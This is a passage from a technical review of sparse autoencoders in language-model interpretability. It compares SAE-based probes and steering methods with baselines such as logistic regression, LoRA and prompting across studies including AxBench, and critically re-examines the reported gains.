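| Red latent and three from the traced circuit | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Choosing latents from the traced circuit produced the requested colour slightly more often than choosing those that fired together with the red latent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The main advantage of using the circuit was that the edits destroyed fewer objects, although they destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images when the prompt was for a blue strawberry.

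An SAE could also supply latents that fire together, so the experiment suggests what tracing might add to SAE-style selection. But the researchers used the same transcoders for every method and did not try the edits with an SAE. Neither they nor Paulo and colleagues compare transcoders with SAEs on editing a language model's circuits or on RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one attribute while leaving others alone.

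## Whether better dictionaries make better probes

Newer SAE designs have improved probes only slightly, if at all, and a classifier trained on the raw activations usually does as well or better. Most of the evidence comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who used 113 datasets in February 2025 to test whether SAE probes help someone who already has good classifiers, and whether newer designs help more than older ones. Some other papers report that SAE probes outperform their baselines, but those baselines tend to be weak.

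### Datasets and probes

Each of the 113 datasets contains texts labelled yes or no. The tasks include recognising front-page headlines, places in Manhattan, ungrammatical sentences, happy tweets and pairs of sentences in which one follows from the other. Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately included tasks they expected to be difficult.

They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and kept the activation on the last token at layer 20, the layer where raw-activation probes did best. They then passed it through JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope. They ranked the latents for each task by the difference in means:

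$$\Delta_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j \in T_1} f_i(\mathbf{x}_j) - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j \in T_0} f_i(\mathbf{x}_j)\right|$$

where $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the training examples with and without the concept. The logistic regression on the top k latents had an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful latents to zero. This formula doesn't take into account how much a latent varies within each class, so a latent with large, noisy values can rank above a weaker one that separates the classes more cleanly.

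Most experiments used k = 16, for probes a person can read, and k = 128, for accuracy. SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, while dictionary width hardly mattered. The researchers therefore used the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths. They based this choice on test scores, which gave the SAEs a slight advantage, but the choice of layer favoured the baselines.

### Adding SAE probes to the available methods

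If a researcher tries many probes and reports the best test score, that score may be due to luck. Kantamneni and Engels describe running into this problem in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study. When they compared the best test scores, SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. But the researchers could not reliably pick the better method using validation data.

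Their main test therefore imitates someone who must choose a method before seeing the test data. Let $P$ be the set of methods that use raw activations: logistic regression, principal component regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For each dataset, the researchers choose the method with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC. They then repeat this with SAE probes added to the set:

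$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P\, \cup\, \text{SAE}} - \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P}$$

Suppose logistic regression has a validation AUC of 0.93 and a test AUC of 0.92, while an SAE probe has 0.94 and 0.90. If the method with the highest validation AUC is chosen, adding the SAE probe to the candidates lowers the test AUC by 0.02. The gain from adding SAE probes can therefore be negative, and it is zero whenever a raw-activation method has the highest validation AUC.

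This works only if the validation data resemble the test data. They do not when the training data are mislabelled or the test set is unfamiliar, so in those conditions the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ample data | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Validation favoured an SAE probe on 14 of 113 datasets; average test AUC fell slightly |
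| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression at any level |
| Covariate shift | Test texts altered in 8 datasets | Logistic regression did better |

The researchers had not expected SAE probes to outperform probes on raw activations when data was ample, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activation. They hoped for an advantage in harder conditions, such as when there are few examples. Many directions in the raw activation then separate the classes by chance, and a probe limited to a small set of meaningful latents might be less likely to learn one of them.

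Based on validation scores, the researchers chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets in the harder conditions, but the average test AUC did not rise. The count is high partly because they always chose an SAE probe when several methods tied with a perfect validation score, which happened often with very few examples.

Offering several SAE probes also creates more chances to pick one that overfits. But this doesn't explain the negative result, because SAE probes also scored lower on average in direct comparisons with logistic regression. The results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B with a TopK SAE, except for a few datasets with ample data where the SAE probe did clearly better. The team did not repeat the covariate shift test on that model.

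### Pruning latents and finding errors in datasets

The altered test texts included translations, harder versions of two language tasks, and texts with the names of cartoon characters in place of those of historical figures. SAE probes might do badly on these because they rely on latents that predict the label only by coincidence. To check this, Kantamneni and colleagues took the SAE probe's top eight latents on three tasks where it had done poorly. One language model described each latent, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task.

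For two of the tasks, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on altered texts by 0.024 and 0.052. This pruning failed on the third task, recognising politicians. The paper's main text reports an increase of 0.077 for that task but also concludes that the task needs all eight latents, so the figure is probably a decrease. Even where pruning helped, it recovered only a small part of what the probes lost on altered texts.

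The main problem seems to be that the relevant latents were too narrow. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, and it did not fire on the French translation of the phrase. Removing other latents cannot fix this, but a different dictionary might have a latent that covers both languages.

Reading the latents did help the researchers find errors in the datasets. In one dataset, a latent that fired mostly on punctuation distinguished human texts from ChatGPT texts with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts ended with a full stop more often. The researchers later found the same flaw without an SAE, by running their logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

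They also found a latent for ungrammatical text that disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Against the corrected labels, logistic regression and the single latent were about equally accurate overall, but the latent did considerably better on the mislabelled sentences. It must therefore have done worse on the correctly labelled ones, so it would be more useful for finding label errors than for classifying sentences accurately.

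### Eight designs on the same datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether newer designs make better probes by comparing eight SAE designs dating from October 2023 to December 2024, counting the original and an updated ReLU SAE separately. The SAEs came from the SAEBench suite and were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents each. For each SAE, they averaged the test AUC of 16-latent probes over the datasets. They then used each design's score at its best L0, because scores at a single L0 were noisy.

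Newer designs scored slightly higher with ample data, but this trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences between individual designs. Newer designs may also have done slightly better in the harder conditions. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls any gain "marginal at best". Because the newer designs reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity, Kantamneni and Engels concluded that reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness. They suggested training SAEs directly for the tasks people care about, even if reconstruction gets slightly worse.

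This result doesn't rule out a small improvement. With only eight designs, the correlation between date and score would have to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. The SAEs were also fairly narrow, and on SAEBench the designs differed most at about 65,000 latents. Finally, many of the datasets are easy, so an improvement on the difficult ones would have less effect on the average. Logistic regression had an AUC of at least 0.99 on 21 of the 46 datasets for which the paper lists individual scores on Gemma-2-9B.

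In Chanin's audit, repeated evaluations of one SAE on these datasets varied little. The threshold for a reliable difference was 0.004 for probes with one latent and 0.008 for probes with five. Scores on the datasets also distinguished well among four BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs throughout training.

But retraining an SAE can change its score more than evaluating it again does. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three random seeds each. When probes used 16 latents, as Kantamneni and colleagues' did, a different variant scored best with each seed. SAEBench has only one SAE for each combination of design, width and L0, so some of the differences between its designs may also be due to chance.

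The choice of language model affected the scores more than these design differences did. The table shows Chanin's average accuracy for four public SAEs across the 113 datasets.

| Model | Latents in the SAE | One-latent probe | Five-latent probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32,000 | 69.0% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,000 | 74.2% | 78.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,000 | 76.3% | 80.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65,000 | 76.3% | 80.0% |

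An SAE with random weights can score well above chance. In a separate run with five latents, one scored 0.745, while a trained SAE with the same L0 scored 0.881. Training therefore accounted for only about a third of the trained SAE's improvement over random guessing.

The level of sparsity can also reverse or create a difference between designs. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compares JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs trained on a billion tokens from Gemma-2-2B. At low L0, both made poor sparse probes, and their latents' directions overlapped most. At high L0, JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this problem by using the best L0 for each design.

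### A 2026 design on the same test

*Shaped SAEs*, from October 2026, describes a design intended to make individual latents more selective. The matched filter SAE first applies a learned linear map to the activation, then compares the result with a set of directions $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_j$ of length one:

$$\mathbf{z} = W_e\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_e, \qquad w_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{\mathbf{d}}_j \cdot \mathbf{z}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d \sum_{j \in S} w_j \hat{\mathbf{d}}_j + \mathbf{b}_d$$

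$S$ contains the k latents with the largest $w_j$. In a TopK SAE, a latent can be selected because its encoder weights have a large norm or its bias is high, even if its direction matches the activation poorly. Here all the directions have the same norm and no latent has its own bias, so $w_j$ depends more on how well each direction matches the activation.

On SAEBench's small set of probing tasks, the new SAEs beat the TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at two layers of Gemma-2-2B, but on the wider set of 113 datasets they were only marginally better. A Matryoshka SAE from the team that introduced the design, with 32,000 latents and an L0 of 40, did about as well as the new SAEs at one layer and better at the other. It was trained on different data, so this comparison is approximate.

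The paper also claims that results from newer SAEs, including its own, answer the objection that SAE probes do not consistently beat probes on dense activations. But its "dense" baseline probe uses at most 32 of the activation's 2,304 entries, so beating it does not answer the objection.

### Pooling latents over tokens

Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiments used only the last token of each text. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed raw-activation probes when the probes used the whole text. They took each latent's highest value on any token and tested the probes on a single synthetic dataset about biological weapons.

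Max pooling across tokens suits SAEs. If a latent represents a concept, its highest value shows how strongly the concept appears anywhere in the text, even if the latent is inactive on the last token.

The Anthropic team pooled raw activations the same way for their baseline, taking the highest value of each entry. This puts the baseline at a disadvantage because individual entries usually don't represent concepts, and the highest values may come from different tokens, so the result can be a combination that never occurred on any token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline works poorly.

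They replaced it with a probe that learns which tokens to use, much as a model's own attention does:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{q}}}{\sum_s e^{\mathbf{x}_s \cdot \mathbf{q}}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{q}$ determines how much weight each token receives, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction the probe reads. If a text has three tokens and $\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{q}$ is 0, 0 and 3, the third token gets about 91% of the weight. This probe recognised places in Manhattan with an AUC of 0.872, compared with 0.780 for logistic regression on the last token.

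The researchers chose among the methods with validation data, as before, and counted how often an SAE probe won:

| SAE probes | Baselines | Datasets won by SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Pooled or last token | Attention probe or last token | 8.7% |

Pooling helps SAE probes, but more than half of their apparent wins disappeared once the baseline could also use the whole text. The paper reports testing 60 datasets but lists results for 46, and its percentages match 1 win out of 46 without pooling, 9 with pooling, and 4 once the baseline could also use the whole text. With so few wins, it is uncertain how much of the SAE advantage remains, but the baselines won on most datasets.

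### Other ways to read the latents

Gallifant and colleagues also reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat probes on hidden states, in their case on safety-related classification tasks. They pooled latents over tokens, converted each to 0 or 1, and trained a classifier on all the latents instead of a small selection. Their hidden-state baseline used only the last token, according to the critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026).

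Kantamneni and colleagues converted their own pooled latents to 0s and 1s, using the same threshold, and this made the probes worse. They did not reproduce the whole method, so they did not show that it would perform worse than an attention probe on Gallifant and colleagues' tasks. The survey adds that the papers use different latents, classifiers and baselines, so pooling may not be the only reason their results differ.

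Another approach is to train the dictionary to preserve the information that linear probes use. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) adds a term to the reconstruction loss that compares the best linear predictions from the original activations with the best ones from the SAE's compressed version. Two SAEs with the same reconstruction error can differ greatly on this measure, because the error may or may not fall on directions the probe uses.

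On GPT-2 small, the extra term reduced the difference between the two sets of predictions by 10.6–11.4% without making reconstruction worse. But the term did not improve probes restricted to a few latents in a matched pair of SAEs for a Pythia model. A dictionary can therefore preserve more of the information that a dense probe uses without concentrating a concept in fewer latents. One pair of SAEs is little evidence, though, and the result might differ on other tasks.

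### Whether a perfect dictionary would win

One commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that even an ideal SAE, with one latent for each of the model's true features, might lose on these 113 datasets. The model may not represent a concept such as logical entailment as a single feature at layer 20, or at any layer. Or the concept may combine too many features for a probe with a small k to capture. A dense probe can still do fairly well in these cases by adding up many weakly related signals.

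The commenter suggested letting each method choose its own layer for each task. A respondent accepted that using a single layer somewhat favours dense probes, but did not expect the change to make much difference. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage for probing, and recommend tests on models whose features are known.

*SynthSAEBench* provides such a test with artificial activations. Each concept is one known direction, so an SAE with the correct latents could in principle detect each concept with a single latent. The best SAEs, which used Matryoshka training with BatchTopK, reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression on the same activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, with a decision threshold tuned for each feature.

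Missing or compound concepts can't explain this difference, since the test uses the true features. The paper attributes it to a limitation of current SAE designs. But logistic regression had labels for every feature it learned to detect, while the SAEs had to find the features in unlabelled activations. The result therefore does not show whether another SAE design could reach 0.974 without labels.

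## Whether better dictionaries make better steering

Probes depend on the directions that an SAE's latents read, while steering adds the directions they write, so a new design could improve steering without improving probing. But so far, steering has depended more on which latents researchers choose than on which SAE design they use. On AxBench, the benchmark behind most of this debate, SAEs did poorly when researchers chose latents by their descriptions, but scored higher when they chose latents by their effect on the model's output. In one 2026 test, SAEs came close to LoRA, but only on concepts they already represented well, and prompting still did better.

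### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering at two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAEs. Each concept therefore came with an SAE latent that supposedly represented it.

Some of the methods need labelled examples. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses. Besides prompting and the difference of means, the main methods were:

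- **SAE:** add the direction of the latent whose description supplied the concept.
- **SAE with labels:** add the direction of the latent that best separates the labelled examples.
- **Linear probe:** add the weights of a probe trained on the examples.
- **ReFT-r1:** add a direction trained both to detect the concept and to make the example responses more likely. Wu and colleagues introduced this method in the same paper.
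- **LoRA and LoReFT:** finetune on the responses that contain the concept. LoReFT trains small edits to the activations instead of the weights.

The model then answered 10 general instructions per concept. For methods that add a direction, the researchers tried 14 strengths, picked the one that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. They also tested how well most of the methods detect the concept in new text. The averages cover all four layers.

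| Method | Detection, AUC | Steering, average | Steering, 9B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
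| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Using labels to choose the latent made SAEs much better at detection but slightly worse at steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore do little to make the model write about it.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAE scores partly reflect poor descriptions, which tend to name individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. They tested only JumpReLU SAEs, so AxBench alone does not show whether another design would steer better.

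### How one zero affects the score

The score is the harmonic mean of the judge model's ratings for the concept ($C$), the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$), or zero if any of them is zero:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Jørgensen and Hansen give examples from their run of the benchmark. A model steered with a "China" latent recommended sights in Beijing when asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. Its answer was rated 1 for fluency, 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0. A concert review steered with a "poster" latent kept mentioning posters and was rated 1 on all three, so its overall score was 1. The ordinary average of the ratings is 1 in both cases.

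A better example came from an "alcohol" latent. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then warned against drinking too much. The ratings were 1 for fluency and 2 for the other two criteria, so the score was 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5.

The lowest score above zero is 1, which a text gets when all three ratings are 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83% of the SAE-steered texts scored zero. A zero is easy to get because weak steering may leave the concept out and strong steering makes the model ignore the instruction. Wu and colleagues found that raising steering strength reduced instruction-following for every method.

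### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied that the problem was the choice of latents. People usually describe a latent by the text that activates it, but steering depends on how the latent changes the output.

One example is a latent at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, at layer 22, promotes the word "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

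To find latents of the second sort without labels, Arad and colleagues use an output score. They first apply the logit lens, which treats the latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ as if it were the model's final activation:

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_i = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is the model's final normalisation and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The 20 tokens with the highest scores are the ones the latent should promote. The researchers then give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and strengthen the latent a great deal. Among the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest and combine its rank $r$ and probability $p$:

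$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

$|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A token with a probability of 0.1 cannot rank below tenth, so in a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of tokens the rank barely matters. The output score is close to the probability that steering gives to one of the latent's own tokens. The score was 0.81 for the "hair" latent and 0.000005 for the "primary" latent.

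Latents in the first half of the model mostly had output scores near zero, and high scores appeared mainly in the last third. Few latents both fired on the tokens associated with them and promoted those tokens, so choosing latents by what activates them can favour ones that steer badly.

Arad and colleagues tested the score on AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, keeping only the concepts whose latents passed a threshold.

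| SAE steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun by Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper claims a two- to threefold improvement, but it gets that figure by comparing its filtered results with the published ones. Filtering improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31 over the score from the team's own rerun. At layer 31, most of the increase over the published score came from rerunning the test.

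Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have sampled different instructions or that the judge may be unstable. Their procedure also differed in ways that could raise scores. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and matched the type of instruction to the concept, so a mathematical concept came with a maths problem. They also averaged each rating over five texts before taking the harmonic mean. For example, if one text gets a 0 on the instruction, another gets a 0 on the concept, and all their other ratings are a perfect 2, both texts score 0 separately. Averaging their ratings first gives 2, 1 and 1, and a score of 1.2.

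Filtering also removes concepts, whereas the supervised methods' scores cover all 500 at each layer. The paper does not rescore those methods on the remaining concepts, which may be easier for them too. The claim that SAEs rival supervised methods therefore rests on an uneven comparison. The evidence that output scores predict steering is stronger. In a separate test on 50 neutral prompts, keeping the latents with high scores made the model produce their tokens about twice as often, while keeping random sets of the same size had no significant effect.

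### Why detection scores are a poor guide

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) measured how far activation-based scores can differ from real effects. The study used one SAE for each of four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and tasks such as naming capitals, completing patterns and adding numbers. The outcome was the log-probability of the correct answer.

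For each latent, they fitted a linear probe across prompts. Its coefficient predicts how much the log-probability changes when the activation moves one unit along the latent's direction. They then moved the activation slightly forward and backward along that direction and measured the actual rate of change. For the latents with the largest coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the measured rate, depending on the model.

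Choosing the latents with the largest coefficients exaggerates the mismatch. When Guo and colleagues used a different statistical method to choose latents, the coefficients were still about 20 to 35 times the estimated effect.

In a simple example of this from the paper, two entries of an activation are always equal, and the model's output depends only on the second. A probe on the first entry predicts the output perfectly, but steering that entry alone has no effect. Observing the model on text where the two entries are always equal cannot show which one it uses.

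The probe also often failed to predict the direction of a change, although this was tested by setting latents to zero instead of steering with them. It predicted the direction correctly in only 17–35% of cases where there was a change. Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong, so the low figure does not mean that most predictions pointed the wrong way. Predictions of no change were common because the probe reads only the last token and many latents had fired only on earlier ones.

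They propose using the model's gradient instead. If $F(\mathbf{x})$ is the log-probability of the answer, the expected effect of a small step along $\mathbf{d}_i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla F(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

One backward pass per prompt is enough to calculate this gradient for any number of latents. The gradient matched the measured effects of small steps almost exactly and predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91–97% of the tests that set latents to zero. In 28 comparisons that used steps as large as each latent's highest observed activation, the gradient identified the latent with the largest effect 16 times, while the probe coefficient did so once.

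At five times that strength, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half of the real effect for most latents, so strong steering can still require a direct test such as the output score. The study also measured effects on the probability of one answer, not whether the steered text was fluent or relevant.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. It reports that latents with directions similar to a supervised probe's tend to steer about equally well, and suggests including these too because feature splitting may have divided one concept among them. If so, single latents might steer more effectively in a dictionary with less splitting, which would be an advantage for Matryoshka SAEs.

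### Building a direction for a chosen latent

An SAE can also help with steering without supplying the direction itself. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, use a linear model to predict how adding a vector $\mathbf{x}$ will change the activity of every latent:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{x}M + \mathbf{b}$$

Each column of $M$ corresponds to one latent, and $\mathbf{b}$ is the part of the predicted change that is the same for every vector. To steer towards a concept, the researchers take the column for that concept's latent, scale it to length one and subtract a direction that represents the effects of $\mathbf{b}$. The aim is to activate the chosen latent with few side effects.

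The team's method worked much better than the more obvious approach of using the pseudoinverse of $M$ to solve the equation for the vector that changes only the chosen latent. Across nine goals, such as anger, weddings and writing in French, the team's method had an average score of 0.36, compared with 0.12 for the pseudoinverse. For London, the scores were 0.54 and 0.07.

These scores are not on AxBench's scale, and the comparison with the pseudoinverse doesn't show how much the method gains over the latent's own direction. The method still changes what a better dictionary would need to provide, because it uses the latents to measure the effects of steering. Their encoders therefore matter even if their decoder directions steer poorly.

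### SAEs close to LoRA

Jørgensen and Hansen returned to AxBench in 2026 with better labels for the latents. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, and used the tags that people had given their posts as concepts. For each latent and post, they calculated the share of tokens on which the latent fired. If the share exceeded a threshold $\tau$, they counted the latent as predicting the tag. They scored each match with a version of F1:

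$$\mathrm{F1}^c = \max_{\tau} \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + w\,\mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}, \qquad w = \frac{(1 - \pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1 - \pi)}$$

TP is the number of tagged posts that the latent flags, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of untagged posts it flags. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and the researchers set $\pi_0$ to 0.001.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a latent flags 60 of them and 20 other posts. Ordinary F1, with $w = 1$, is 120 / (120 + 20 + 40) = 0.67. Here $\pi$ is 0.01, so $w$ is about 10 and the score falls to 0.33. The formula favours latents that rarely fire strongly on posts without the tag.

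The team dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They clamped each latent at values from 100 to 575 and chose the best value for each pair by cross-validation on 20 instructions.

On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench (about 0.6). Prompting was still better overall, but most of the gap disappeared when only the concept rating was counted. This suggests that the latents introduced the right concepts and that steering lost most of its points on fluency or instruction-following. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model.

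The comparison with LoRA has several weaknesses:

- **Labels:** the pipeline used tagged posts to choose and name the latents. The same posts could have supplied a difference of means, which the researchers did not test.
- **Concepts:** they tested only tags that a latent already matched well. AxBench fixed its list of concepts in advance.
- **Baseline:** the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts and different layers. Prompting scored higher on the new tags than on AxBench's descriptions, perhaps because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have improved as well.
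- **Models:** the researchers could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its public SAEs.

Tuning the strength for each latent is less likely to explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen write that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all latents, but *AxBench* describes choosing the best strength separately for each concept. The new study did use more instructions to choose each strength.

Removing the output score from the pipeline made only a modest difference. Matching latents to tags uses only activations, so this result partly contradicts the view that activations are a poor guide to steering. Even without the output score, the selected latents steered better than random ones when both used the Neuronpedia descriptions, so the new labels were not the only reason for the gain. A strict match with a common topic may pick out latents that also affect the output.

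Sparsity had little effect on steering. SAEs with a higher L0 did about as well as those used for the main results, which had 131,000 latents and an L0 of about 10. All were JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, so the improvement over the published scores did not require a new design.

The judge may also have scored SAEs too low. When steering with a latent labelled "cavalry" changed a question about a chicken into one about a horse, the judge gave the text 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give higher scores than the judge on some ratings, but the researchers found no clear bias for or against any method.

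### Five designs and 90 SAEs

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares SAE designs on steering. Xu Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, covering three language models, six sparsity levels and the ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU designs. They scored each SAE for automated interpretability, as in SAEBench, and for steering, as in AxBench. The steering test used 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, with each latent's automatically generated description as the target concept.

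The study used Kendall's $\tau_b$ to measure how well an SAE's interpretability predicts its steering performance, and found a value of 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). If there are no ties, $\tau_b$ is the share of SAE pairs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. So the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

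The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, and close to zero or slightly negative at L0 values of 520 and 820. Among Gated SAEs it was −0.20, which was not statistically significant. This study is compatible with Jørgensen and Hansen's result on sparsity, although they present their result as contrary to it. Interpretability can be a better guide to steering at low L0 even if low L0 does not itself improve steering.

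Wang and colleagues then tried selecting latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. They give the model a neutral phrase, strengthen one latent, and calculate

$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\text{steered}} + \log p_{\text{original}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the most likely token in that run. If steering raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8, $\Delta C$ is −1.39. The method selects latents with large changes in either direction. Unlike the output score, it does not check which tokens the latent promotes.

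| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper claims an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but these figures give increases of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average. Even that is probably too high, because the researchers tried several subsets of latents, some with only a few members, and kept the one that steered best for each SAE. Choosing a subset by its steering score makes the gain look larger than it would be on new concepts.

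More interpretable SAEs did not gain more from selection. The correlation between interpretability and gain was −0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The paper concludes that interpretability stops mattering for the latents that steer best. The result does not fully support this, because it concerns each SAE's percentage gain rather than its final score. An SAE that starts with a low score can have a large percentage gain and still steer worse than others.

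No SAE design consistently outperformed the others. BatchTopK had the largest and most consistent gains from selection, and Gated SAEs also gained a lot, but this does not show that either steered best in absolute terms. Each SAE also had its own list of concepts, so some designs may have had easier ones. The study did not include Matryoshka SAEs.

### Selection compared with architecture

Selecting latents by their change in confidence raised average steering scores by 104–147%, compared with 71–80% for selecting them by output score in the same experiment. In Arad and colleagues' rerun of AxBench, selecting by output score raised steering scores by 86% at one layer and 21% at another.

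New designs have generally brought smaller gains than choosing latents well. In Kaneko and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 Large, TopK SAEs improved on ordinary SAEs by 11% for sentiment and 20% for truthfulness, while their own Sparse-to-Sparse training improved on ordinary SAEs by 35% and 70%. These percentages come from different tests, so the comparison is rough. Changing the activation rule seems to matter less than choosing latents well, but a larger change to training might matter about as much. Gains from design and selection could also add up, since selection by output works with any design.

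Much of the gain from selection comes from leaving out concepts whose latents have little effect, which doesn't help someone who wants to steer with one of those concepts. For that person, a better dictionary would have an effective latent for more of the concepts people ask for. To measure this, researchers would have to fix a list of concepts in advance, find the best latent for each one in every SAE, and count failures as zeros. None of these studies compared designs this way.

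## What a wider dictionary does to probing and steering

In most SAE designs, widening the dictionary has hardly changed the accuracy of probes, and it has often made it harder to remove a concept by switching off a few latents. One likely reason is that many of the extra latents represent narrower versions of concepts the SAE already had. A wider dictionary reconstructs activations better, and its latents are easier to describe on average. It could also help with single-latent steering, which requires a latent that represents the concept well, if the extra latents represent concepts that were missing.

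### Rare concepts and finer pieces

A wider SAE can use its extra latents for concepts that were too rare to get their own latent in a narrower one, such as a particular London borough. It can also divide one concept among several narrower latents, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues showed in 2023 that widening an SAE leads to feature splitting.

A wider dictionary can use its extra latents for new concepts or for finer pieces of existing ones, and both reduce the reconstruction error. A latent for a rare concept corrects a large error on a few tokens. A latent for Python code corrects a smaller error on more tokens, because a general code latent adds the same direction for every programming language and misses what is specific to Python. The training loss depends only on the total error, so it doesn't favour new concepts over finer pieces.

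Greater width also helps with existing concepts, because wider SAEs show less hedging, in which a latent mixes in part of a related concept.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for how reconstruction error falls with width, which *The Geometric Wall* (2026) tests across layers:

$$L(n, k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

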